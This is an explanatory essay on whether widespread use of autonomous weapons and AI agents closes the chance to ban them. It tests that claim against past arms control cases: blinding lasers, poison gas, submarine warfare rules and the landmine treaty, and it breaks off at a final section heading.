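# Whether mass use of autonomous weapons and AI agents closes the chance to ban them

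## What a ban in advance is, and how use could rule it out

For more than a decade, campaigners have asked governments to ban autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person approving the strike, before armies come to rely on them. In November 2026 a United Nations conference in Geneva extended the talks by two years but again gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. By then Russia and Ukraine had fought for years with very large numbers of drones, some of which could do part of their work without a pilot, and companies had begun to hand whole tasks to AI systems. The open question now is whether use on that scale makes a ban harder to agree on, or impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters after the conference that the way to a binding treaty was "still open; it's not closed" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*,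 2026).

### The terms

A ban in advance, or pre-emptive ban, is a prohibition that states agree to before the thing they prohibit is in regular use. An army has fielded a weapon when ordinary units have it and use it routinely; a prototype or a handful of trial strikes does not count. The prohibition window is the period in which enough of the necessary parties could still agree on a ban and make it work. Which parties are necessary is disputed, and the answer matters for judging whether the window has closed.

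A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that states are to forbid, whatever its benefits. It need not cover a whole technology. For example, Cordula Droege of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quoted in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*, said that her organisation wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour their users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest.

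An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where. Diplomats have argued for years over the wording of the definition. In December 2025 the UN's expert group on these weapons, the GGE on LAWS, provisionally defined one in its *Rolling text* (2025) as a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* described the word "identify" as one of the most debated issues of that session. The wording matters because, if a weapon must perform every listed function to meet the definition, each added verb excludes some weapons.

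Human control is the degree to which a person chooses the target, understands the system and can stop it. With a remotely piloted drone, a person chooses each target, even if software steers the drone over the last stretch (terminal guidance). At the next level down, a person supervises the weapon and can stop it but does not approve each shot. Paul Scharre (2024), in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, counted at least 30 countries with air and missile defences, or systems that protect vehicles from rockets, that can work this way. The reason, he explained in Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, is that a crew that had to study each incoming missile and press a button would sometimes be too late. At the lowest level, no person takes part after launch. In an AFP interview that HeadTopics carried as *Red Cross calls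 for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, gave the example of loitering munitions, which search for an enemy radar and dive onto it. He also counts anti-personnel mines as autonomous weapons, so autonomy in this sense does not need AI.

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with software tools over many steps, with little supervision. Most agents have nothing to do with weapons, but the same levels of human supervision apply to them. A person may approve each step, watch and interrupt if necessary, or find out afterwards what the agent did.

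The main forum for the debate on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, and states agreed to the laser ban in 1995, before armies had fielded the weapon. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A single government can therefore prevent a ban once it values the weapon enough, or for reasons unrelated to use, such as a general dislike of binding rules.

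### The claim, strong and weak

The strong form of the claim is that once armies or companies have fielded a technology at scale, it can no longer be banned. The weak form is that a ban remains possible but is harder to achieve and covers less. People switch between the two without noticing. Droege made the weak claim when she said that without regulation it would be "much more difficult to put the genie back in the bottle", but her words appeared under a headline that AI weapons would soon be "impossible to control", which is closer to the strong one.

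Scharre, who works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made this claim early, in a widely read essay that Foreign Affairs published on 29 February 2024. He discussed a report from the Ukrainian company Saker that its Saker Scout drone had attacked autonomously on a small scale. Nobody had independently verified the report, but Scharre concluded that "the window to regulate autonomous weapons is closing fast."

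Scharre gives two different reasons for doubting an all-out ban. He first thought one unlikely because the weapons were not yet fully developed, so governments did not know how harmful or valuable they would be and would not give up something promising on uncertain evidence. By the end of the essay, he thinks a full ban is probably futile because the military value is "simply too great". Uncertainty gives governments a reason to wait only until use shows what the weapons can do, but use may also confirm that they are too valuable to give up. He recommended a narrower ban, on autonomous weapons that target people, agreed before their use became widespread. That puts him nearer the weak form than his talk of a closing window suggests.

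Warnings that the chance to control autonomous weapons is closing go back at least nine years. CNAS published *We’re Losing Our Chance to Regulate Killer Robots* (2017) in November 2017, more than four years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In November 2026 supporters of controls were calling the Geneva conference the "last best chance", according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). The chance may be closing slowly, or the claim may be too vague for any event to contradict, so it needs testing on cases where the outcome is known.

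Not everyone would see a narrower rule as a loss. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, uses the 1996 protocol on landmines to argue that regulation would probably do more than an outright ban to make such weapons comply with international law.

### How use could close the window

Armies first come to depend on the weapons. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, and Scharre describes how both armies in Ukraine jam those links and hunt the pilots, so a drone that can carry on by itself is valuable. Units that receive such drones train with them and plan around them, and after a while a ban would take away something they use every day. Katja Creutz of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs sees Ukraine and Gaza as testing grounds that make automated warfare normal and build it into military structures. In Human Rights Watch's *Global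 Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International's Carolyn Horn called for negotiations "before these systems become entrenched in military practice".

Once one army depends on the weapon, its enemy has a reason to want it too, and neither will give it up first. Scharre expects each side to answer the other's automation with more of its own. But this shows only that neither will disarm alone, and a treaty would let them disarm together. *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua that relied on the Guardian, reports that Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol in November 2026, though it has as much reason as any country to want these drones. This is only weak evidence that countries that depend on the weapon would accept a ban,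 because Ukraine gave up little by taking this position while Russia was opposed, and the protocol campaigners sought would have prohibited some autonomous weapons and only regulated others.

Use also blurs the line between what a ban would allow and what it would forbid. Scharre calls the move to a drone that searches for its own targets "a small technical step". Remotely controlled and autonomous drones can share the same airframe, camera and warhead, and the difference may lie in the software. WGCU reported in November 2026 that people still remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. Anews noted in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) that public information does not always establish how far a person was involved in a given attack. So negotiators have to separate allowed from forbidden versions of equipment that soldiers already carry,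 and inspectors have to find a difference that may not be visible from outside.

Sellers may also obstruct a ban. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how groups with an interest in a technology build up around it and later obstruct its control. The article concerns technology in general, and arms makers are a somewhat special case because their main customers are the governments that would sign the treaty. A government can cancel its own orders, but it will find that harder when the orders support jobs and exports.

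Last, copies of the technology spread. Human rights groups cited by WGCU warn that it is becoming cheap and easy to use, and that wider military adoption raises the danger of terrorists or repressive police forces getting it. A treaty binds the governments that join it but does little about a militia with commercial drones and a copied program, and each government can point to that militia as a reason to keep its own weapons.

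### How use could open it

A ban needs evidence, and using a weapon produces it. In its statement to the UN Security Council, *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight*, the ICRC recalled that promoters advertised chemical weapons in the First World War as more benign than artillery. Such claims are hard to answer before a weapon has been used, because there are no casualties to count.

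A weapon is also easier to define once it is in use. The Geneva talks had no shared working definition of an autonomous weapon in 2017, and had a provisional one by the end of 2025. The drones can't be given credit for that, since eight years of drafting might have produced a definition anyway, but delegates could at least argue about machines that existed.

Finally, soldiers learn what the weapon cannot do. If it fails in bad weather, or the enemy finds a cheap way to counter it, its owners lose little by giving it up. But soldiers may equally learn that it works better than they hoped, which could make its owners less willing to give it up.

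### Two older ideas

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to any technology. Early on, society could still control a technology but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. This supports only the weak form of the claim, because costly and slow control is still possible, though people often cite the dilemma as if it proved that late control fails. Genus and Stirling stress that Collingridge also proposed ways of coping, which include keeping several options open so that nobody depends on a single technology, preferring choices that can be corrected later, and managing entrenchment as it happens. For weapons, that might mean keeping remotely piloted drones good enough that an army could do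 without autonomous ones.

Collingridge does little to explain why some late bans succeed and some early ones fail. The American military lawyer Sean Watts (2015) looked for the answer in the weapons themselves. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, he surveyed the history of weapons from poison and the crossbow to nuclear arms, and named six criteria for telling weapons that tolerate regulation from those that resist it: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. The strong claim rests on only one of these, deployment.

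Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, then applied the model and found signs of both tolerance and resistance to regulation. He judged the resistance stronger, mainly because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be, and thought a widely ratified treaty unlikely in the immediate future. Ten years later, there is still no such treaty. He made his forecast before the mass use of drones in Ukraine and on other grounds, which weakens the case for blaming the drones for the deadlock. His reasoning also implies that battlefield use could remove the main obstacle he saw, by showing how effective the weapons are, or replace it with a worse one.

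### What exactly closes

People who talk of a closing window for a ban conflate the will to agree, the ability to enforce and the ability to reverse course, any of which can fail without the others. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight of any kind. States therefore quite often agree to limits that nobody can check. They made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues attribute this to a loss of trust between rivals, so the ability to enforce may disappear without anyone fielding a new weapon.

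The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets, had political will behind it but no enforcement. Armies had used these weapons for decades when a group of states, tired of vetoes in the CCW, began separate negotiations in 2007 with a deadline and majority voting. The resulting ban has 111 signatories. The United States, Russia and China are not among them, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions since. Scharre holds that a ban on autonomous weapons means nothing without the major military powers, and by that standard the cluster munitions ban failed. Wan and colleagues think it has damaged the reputation of those who use the weapons. This is the dispute over which parties a ban needs, and the strong claim looks much more plausible if Scharre is right than if they are.

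An army can count and destroy its bomblets, but it cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of its targeting software, and its engineers would still know how to rewrite the software. Even a ban with full support and good inspectors might leave a country weeks away from having the weapon again.

### Five questions for every case

The cases that follow differ in almost everything, from gas shells to office software, so each has to answer the same questions.

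1. How widely was the thing in use when governments sought a limit? Trials, a few special units and general issue are different situations.
2. How useful was it? For a weapon this means what it adds that its user cannot get as cheaply by other means. Without an answer, a ban that worked because it came early looks just like a ban on something nobody much wanted.
3. Who had to agree? A rule for 128 states under consensus faces different obstacles from a rule that a willing group, or a single legislature, can adopt.
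4. What harm was visible at the time, and to whom?
5. Did the limit last? Watts notes that some weapons rules won agreement at first and then proved wholly inadequate in war, so signatures alone do not settle it.

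## Blinding lasers: banned in 1995 before armies fielded them

Campaigners often cite Protocol IV of the CCW, which outlawed blinding lasers in October 1995, as evidence that governments can ban a weapon before armies field it. Even people who consider it a poor model for autonomous weapons agree that the ban has worked, but people disagree about why. If it held because it came early, that supports the claim that use ends the chance to ban a weapon. The timing may have mattered much less if the ban held because few armies wanted the weapon.

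### How close the weapons were to service

Armies in the 1990s already used lasers to measure distances and mark targets. A blinding laser uses the beam itself as the weapon. The eye focuses the light onto the retina, which burns. Binoculars and gunsights worsen the injury by concentrating the beam.

Human Rights Watch (1995) disclosed ten American programmes in May 1995, all of which seemed able to blind people. In September its fuller report, *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), listed five weapons that existed as prototypes and cited estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million without fully fielding any. Two of the five, Stingray and Dazer, went to the Gulf War in 1991, but nobody used them there. The closest to service was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a 42-pound device on an M16 rifle, which the Army said could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. On 31 August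 1995 the government approved a contract for fifty prototypes, the first step in a plan to buy about 2,500. A review before full production was due in early 1997.

The Chinese arms maker Norinco showed a tripod-mounted laser, the ZM-87, at arms fairs in Manila and Abu Dhabi in the spring of 1995. According to its specifications, it could directly injure eyes at two to three kilometres, and its sales leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as a major application. A notice carried by the Acronym Institute described blinding lasers as "on the verge of large-scale production" before the ban, which overstated the progress of at least one of them, the LCMS.

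Before the ban, in the early 1980s, British warships carried a blinding laser called the "Laser Dazzle Sight", which Britain later gave up. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) calls it the only blinding laser that anyone had deployed. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported that a flash from an Iraqi bunker had blinded an American soldier in 1991, and that the ICRC counted him among the first known victims. Ordinary laser rangefinders can also blind people by accident, so the injury does not prove that Iraq had a blinding weapon.

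### From science fiction to a treaty

*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) traces the idea of a ban to the 1970s, when diplomats classed blinding lasers as future weapons and found napalm more urgent. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states with an interest in the weapons objected, and most of the others thought they were science fiction, according to Doswald-Beck, who worked on the treaty for the ICRC. Sweden raised the issue at the UN General Assembly in 1986 and 1987 and met the same indifference.

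The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 to collect evidence. The early ones covered technical and medical questions. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, so the third meeting compared blindness with other war injuries. At the last meeting, most participants, who included 37 officials from 22 countries, favoured a new protocol to the CCW, though they disagreed about whether existing law already forbade the weapon. Doswald-Beck recalls that many officials struggled with the idea of any limit on harm to soldiers during combat.

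The chance to ban blinding lasers came from the outcry over landmines, which led France to request a conference to review the CCW in 1993. Sweden pressed until the preparations left room for a new protocol. By January 1995, 25 countries supported one on lasers. Only the United States opposed having one at all. Laser Focus World, in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, quoted the US delegate Michael Matheson, who did not think such a protocol "advisable".

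Washington's record was inconsistent. In 1987 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger condemned the possible Soviet development of lasers that could blind soldiers. A year later US Army lawyers defended such lasers as lawful in a memorandum reproduced in the ICRC's casebook. They took Sweden's failures as a sign that a prohibition lacked international support. The US position changed within a few months in 1995. Human Rights Watch's disclosures and the press coverage prompted a high-level Pentagon review, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in favour of a ban. On 1 September, a day after the LCMS contract, Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" and supported negotiations.

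The LCMS and the ZM-87 also helped the campaign. Doswald-Beck thinks they led many ministries to stop believing that such weapons were far off or might never come. When the conference opened in Vienna on 25 September, nobody knew whether China would agree, but the next day its delegate said he was ready to negotiate. A few of the states most concerned settled the hardest wording on 3 October. Two days later the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the LCMS, and on 13 October the conference adopted the protocol. Norinco reportedly withdrew its laser from sale. The protocol came into force in July 1998, and an older UN treaty record, *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, lists 109 parties.

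### What the protocol forbids

Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if that is only one of their purposes in combat. It protects the naked eye and eyes behind glasses or contact lenses. States may not transfer such weapons to anyone. *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) calls this the first ban on both the use and the transfer of a conventional weapon.

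The protocol still allows laser rangefinders, target markers, dazzlers, which blind briefly, and lasers that kill. Article 3 exempts blinding that is a side effect of legitimate use, including use against optical equipment. Article 2 requires states to take feasible precautions against permanent blindness, including training. This duty falls on states because Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war crimes charges. Germany's delegation replied that the conference should worry about potential victims, not potential war criminals.

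Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four states objected that a production ban would need verification, and that there was no time to negotiate it. States may therefore still build and stockpile the weapons, and the protocol has no inspectors.

The exemption for optical equipment is the weakest point. A laser aimed at binoculars can blind the person holding them without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call such an injury incidental, but her reading is not in the text. Article 4 may also become outdated, because it defines permanent blindness as loss of sight with "no prospect of recovery". A critic at Just Security argues that advances in treating blindness will undermine the assumption that recovery is impossible, and that laws that denounce a particular technology can quickly become obsolete.

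### The ICRC's argument and Crootof's reply

Before the November 2026 conference, the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* told governments that "taking action early pays off" and cited as proof Protocol IV, which prohibited blinding lasers before their use became widespread. Natalie Nunn argues similarly in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) that states drew a clear line on lasers early, while landmines, which armies already had in their arsenals, proved much harder to regulate.

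In the same paper, the ICRC says that autonomous weapons "are already a reality" and are spreading fast. In 1995 the United States had just ordered fifty prototype lasers. The comparison with blinding lasers therefore works only if the relevant threshold is widespread use and autonomous weapons have not yet reached it.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, made a different argument against the comparison in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She was answering Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, which had urged CCW states to ban autonomous weapons as they had banned blinding lasers in 1995. She called the laser ban by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon, but thought it had succeeded for reasons that do not apply to autonomous weapons.

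Crootof combined her own study of past bans with Watts's criteria and arrived at twelve conditions that favour a ban:

- The weapon is ineffective, other means can do a similar job, it is unlikely to disrupt war or society, and no state has yet built it into its armed forces.
- It resembles familiar weapons, and states have regulated it or something like it before.
- It causes needless suffering, it is indiscriminate by nature, and it is notorious enough to stir the public.
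- States are committed to the rule, the rule is clear and narrow, and others can identify violations.

Blinding lasers met many of Crootof's conditions for a successful ban. States knew exactly what they were giving up, kept every other military use of lasers, and could often use a dazzler instead. By her count, autonomous weapons clearly meet only one condition, an active civil society campaign. They can react faster than any person and work where no person could survive, and they need not cause unusual injuries. Violations of a ban would also be very hard to detect. She had already argued in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015) that such weapons existed and that nobody had defined them coherently. She still thought law could help, and recommended a new framework treaty with protocols on accountability and proliferation.

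Her point about military value is strong, and Human Rights Watch concedes part of it, writing that blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare". It replies that a ban on autonomous weapons is more pressing because they could transform war. That may be so, but it doesn't explain why governments would agree to a ban.

Crootof makes the laser ban look simpler than it was. In Vienna the Americans thought "specifically" covered weapons with blinding as one of several functions, while the French took it to mean "exclusively" and the British preferred "primarily". The ICRC had to press delegates to write the meaning into the text. Dazzlers were also a less certain substitute than she suggests, because some experts held that any laser that dazzles at long range will blind at short range. The ICRC now seeks a narrower ban than the one she criticised. It would prohibit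 only some autonomous weapons, much as Protocol IV forbids only one purpose of lasers.

### A function spread over many weapons

Rosert and Sauer compared how the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons described the problem, whom they won over and where they negotiated. The campaigns against lasers and mines could say briefly that blinding is cruel and that mines maim civilians, and people could picture these injuries. The cover of the ICRC's brochure on lasers showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

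Autonomy leaves no characteristic wound, and it isn't a kind of weapon. Rosert and Sauer describe it as a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, in varying degrees, and that a system may use for some tasks but not others. A campaign to stigmatise "killer robots" therefore has trouble specifying which machines it means. The name also sounds like science fiction, as blinding lasers did in the 1980s, when that impression delayed their ban.

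They recommend asking governments to accept a duty to keep meaningful human control over weapons, which would not require a list of banned weapons. They also recommend basing the campaign on human dignity, since better software may weaken the objection that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. They suggest pressing the CCW to vote by majority, because the convention does not require its customary consensus. They acknowledge that the comparison cannot show which parts of a campaign matter most.

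If they are right, the laser precedent is somewhat weaker for a reason unrelated to usefulness. The Pentagon could end the LCMS with one order, but it would take more than that to remove autonomy from an army whose drones, missiles and air defences each have some.

### Did it hold because it was early?

This case alone cannot show whether the ban succeeded because it came early or because demand was low. In 1995 no army depended on blinding lasers, and few officers were asking for them. Nunn's contrast with landmines has the same problem, because armies had used mines for generations and also considered them indispensable.

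There is good evidence that demand for the weapons was low. According to Human Rights Watch, Perry found little support among senior officers, and a Pentagon official said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding people. None of the participants in the ICRC's meetings argued that the weapons were essential. Smoke and dust weakened the beam, and a soldier who fired the laser could not easily tell whether he had hit anything. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban and had reason to play down the weapons' value, but it also reported that the Army wanted 2,500 LCMS units and that the Marine Corps ranked a laser weapon of this kind fourteenth among 29 types of equipment it needed for close combat.

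The cancellation of the LCMS is more revealing than any of these opinions. In 1994 Army lawyers had written that even a ban on weapons meant solely to blind would not cover it, because its main purpose was to disrupt optics. In September 1995 Human Rights Watch feared that Perry had worded his policy to protect it. The Pentagon cancelled it anyway, eight days before the protocol was adopted. If the Army had badly wanted the weapon, it would probably have used its lawyers' argument to keep it.

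Timing probably also helped. Cancelling fifty prototypes meant giving up little, while after the 1997 review there might have been thousands of lasers and soldiers trained to use them. But Sweden's proposals in the 1980s failed, and governments acted only once they could see a rifle attachment and a sales leaflet. For lasers, the best time for a ban was after the first working weapons existed but before armies issued them widely.

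A clearer test would need a weapon that armies valued highly and gave up before fielding it, or one they hardly wanted and banned only after years of use. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that even states outside the protocol had never produced or used blinding lasers, and suggested that stigma was part of the reason, but armies that saw no use for the weapon would have behaved the same way.

China offers the closest thing to a test of the protocol. On 9 December 2015, two weeks after Crootof wrote that no party had ever violated it, the Chinese military's newspaper reported that the country had been updating its "blinding laser weapons". The Washington Free Beacon called this an apparent violation, and a State Department official voiced concern. Popular Science's *Chinese Soldiers Have Laser Guns* described the lasers as ostensibly for knocking out the optics of drones and armoured vehicles.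 Both reports concerned what Chinese forces owned, and possession alone did not breach the protocol, which forbids use and transfer.

The reports suggest that at least one army now finds portable lasers useful, perhaps because there are more drones and cameras to attack. If China and others use such lasers only against equipment, the ban is restraining armies that could break it. That would be better evidence for the ICRC's view than twenty years in which hardly anyone had the weapon. Such restraint would be hard to confirm, because a soldier can point the same laser at a camera or at a face.

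## Poison gas, submarines and landmines: limits sought after mass use

No army depended on blinding lasers when governments banned them. Poison gas, submarines and anti-personnel landmines are harder cases, because armies and navies had used all three on a huge scale before the main attempts to limit them. Governments still reached agreement on all three, which should not have happened if the strong form of the claim is right. However, the submarine rules collapsed in the Second World War, and the landmine treaty has recently begun to lose members.

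### Gas and submarines after 1918

The first modern rule against gas came before the weapon's mass use and failed to prevent it. At The Hague in 1899, the main European powers agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, German troops at Ypres opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it, so German officials could argue that they had fired no projectile. Within about a year both sides were firing gas shells. By the end of the war the armies had used more than 100,000 tons of gas, which by the usual estimates killed about 90,000 people and injured more than a million.

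German submarines sank about 5,000 merchant ships in the First World War. Germany's decision in early 1917 to sink ships without warning helped bring the United States into the war.

In 1922 the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed a treaty in Washington covering both poison gas and submarines. Britain, which depended on imported food, had wanted to abolish submarines, but France refused. As a compromise, the treaty banned gas and required a submarine to stop and search a merchant ship before attacking it, and to bring the crew to safety before sinking it. The five governments also agreed not to use submarines against merchant ships at all in wars with each other. France never ratified the treaty, so it never took effect, and governments later dealt with the two weapons separately.

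### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

In 1925 governments met in Geneva to discuss the arms trade, and the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave gas only to those that could make their own. The conference instead agreed to ban the use of gas in war, and extended the ban to bacteriological weapons at Poland's suggestion. The resulting protocol came into force in 1928.

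The 1925 Geneva Protocol provided for no inspectors or penalties, and it left states free to make and store gas. France, Britain, the Soviet Union and others weakened it further with reservations, accepting the ban only towards other parties and only as long as the enemy and its allies kept to it. In practice they had promised not to use gas first, and each had a reason to keep a stockpile for retaliation. Japan and the United States signed but did not ratify until the 1970s, so the protocol did not bind either of them during the Second World War.

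The major powers hardly used gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, though they had plenty of it. In 1940 Britain planned to spray gas on its own beaches if Germany invaded. Germany produced about 12,000 tons of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies did not have, but German experts wrongly assumed that the Allies had something similar. In 1943 President Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use gas first and would retaliate if anyone else did. When Churchill asked his military planners in July 1944 to consider gas attacks on Germany, they advised against them, partly because Germany could do the same to British cities.

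This restraint did not protect people who could not retaliate. Italy dropped mustard gas on Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the protocol, and Japan used gas in China for years. Germany murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, with gas in its extermination camps. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s, when Iran had little protection and no comparable arsenal. These cases suggest that fear of retaliation did more than the protocol to keep gas off European battlefields.

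Governments agreed on their strictest limit on chemical weapons in 1993, almost eighty years after Ypres. That year's Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits production and possession and provides for inspections. Almost every state, more than 190 in all, has joined, and by 2023 the members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared.

### The submarine rules

After the 1922 treaty failed, the same five powers tried again in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Article 22 required submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. Lifeboats counted as safe only in suitable weather and close to land or another ship. A protocol of 1936 repeated the rules and invited other states to accept them. Germany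 accepted within weeks, and nearly fifty states had joined by 1939.

The rules required submarines to give up concealment, their only protection. On the surface, a submarine could be sunk by a merchant ship with a single gun, and it had no room for a captured crew. Britain armed its merchant ships, told them to report submarines by radio and encouraged them to ram. Germany started the war under orders that broadly followed the protocol, but one of its submarines sank the liner *Athenia* without warning on the first day of Britain's war, apparently by mistake, and Germany relaxed the orders step by step. By August 1940 it was sinking ships on sight in a large zone around Britain.

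On 7 December 1941, a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy's chief of operations, Harold Stark, sent the order "Execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare." The United States had gone to war in 1917 partly over unrestricted submarine warfare. The historian Joel Ira Holwitt has shown that American naval officers had prepared for the change before the attack, so the order was more than an angry reaction. US submarines sank more than 1,100 Japanese merchant ships, accounting for over half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost.

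After the war, the Allies tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its navy, at Nuremberg. The judges did not hold him guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships, but they found that Germany had broken the 1936 protocol by sinking neutral ships without warning in its declared zones and by ordering crews not to rescue survivors. However, they had also seen a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Admiral Chester Nimitz had also confirmed in written answers that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war. Because of this evidence, the judges did not base Dönitz's ten-year sentence on his breaches of submarine law.

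The judges thus treated the rule as valid law and declined to punish anyone for breaking it. No government has repealed it since.

### Why the two rules fared so differently

Poison gas and submarines both saw mass use in the First World War, and governments tried to limit both within a few years of it. The extent of earlier use therefore can't explain why the limit on gas mostly held while the limit on submarines collapsed.

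Military usefulness explains much of the difference between gas and submarines. Gas depended on the weather, contaminated ground that the attacker's own troops had to cross, and had not won the war for either side in four years. An army that gave it up still had artillery. Obeying the submarine rules, by contrast, made submarines almost useless against shipping, which was the target they were best suited to attack. Navies that broke the rules could threaten Britain's food supply or cripple Japan's industry.

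Retaliation was also a greater threat with gas than with submarines. Germany and Britain could each gas the other's cities. But Germany had far less merchant shipping at risk than Britain did, and Japan's submarines mostly hunted warships, so neither Germany in 1940 nor the United States in 1941 had much to fear from retaliation against its merchant ships.

Protection against attack helped the ban on gas but weakened the rule that submarines must warn merchant ships. By late 1938 Britain had given out about 38 million gas masks, which reduced what an attacker could hope to gain from using gas. Merchant ships had guns, radios and naval escorts, each of which made it more dangerous for a submarine to surface and give a warning. The gas rule was also simpler. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that enemies can easily recognise "no gas" as a limit without negotiating, whereas any rule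 that allows some gas raises questions of how much and where.

In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), a comparison of submarine warfare, bombing and gas in the Second World War, Jeffrey Legro argued instead that the habits and beliefs of each military organisation mattered more than treaties or strategic advantage. Germany's navy had built its submarine force around attacking trade, while neither the British nor the German army had made gas part of how it expected to fight. If he is right, the claim about use needs an important qualification, because dependence on a weapon can fade in peacetime, at least when the weapon was never very good. Every major army had used gas routinely in 1918, yet twenty years later most officers did not want it.

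### The landmine ban

Anti-personnel mines are the clearest case of a ban after mass use. Armies had laid them in enormous numbers since the Second World War. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026) cites the Norwegian Nobel Committee's 1990s estimate that probably more than 100 million were in the ground. The ICRC estimated at the time that mines killed or injured about 26,000 people a year. Both figures were rough, and later surveys suggested that the first was too high, but there was little doubt that most victims were civilians.

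Governments took decades to act on landmines. According to Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 dealt only with who should clear mines, and the CCW's 1980 mine protocol restricted their use without banning them. When CCW members met in 1995 and 1996 to strengthen the protocol, the need for consensus again limited what they could agree on.

Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then bypassed the CCW. In October 1996 he closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Supporters negotiated the text among themselves and adopted it in Oslo in September 1997, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa that December. Members may "never under any circumstances" use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their land within ten,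 and they cannot attach reservations as states had done to the gas protocol.

The United States took part in the final negotiations but asked for an exception for Korea, a delay of several years, an exemption for some mines packed with anti-tank mines, and a right to withdraw in an emergency. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. Russia and China also stayed out. Because the ban was negotiated outside the CCW, where any of the three could have blocked it, they could only decline to join.

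Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, attribute the success of the landmine ban partly to its campaign, which grew from six organisations in 1992 to about 600 by 1996 and could show photographs of maimed civilians. They think weak opposition may have mattered most, since by the 1990s armies had newer ways to protect borders and slow down troops, except perhaps in Korea. Similarly, Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considers governments' views of military usefulness one of the most important influences on past arms control treaties, and notes that the CCW's outright bans mostly cover weapons that states did not want anyway.

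The Ottawa treaty banned anti-personnel landmines after mass use, but many generals thought the mines could be replaced. The treaty is therefore weaker evidence that weapons militaries consider irreplaceable can be banned after mass use.

### What the ban changed

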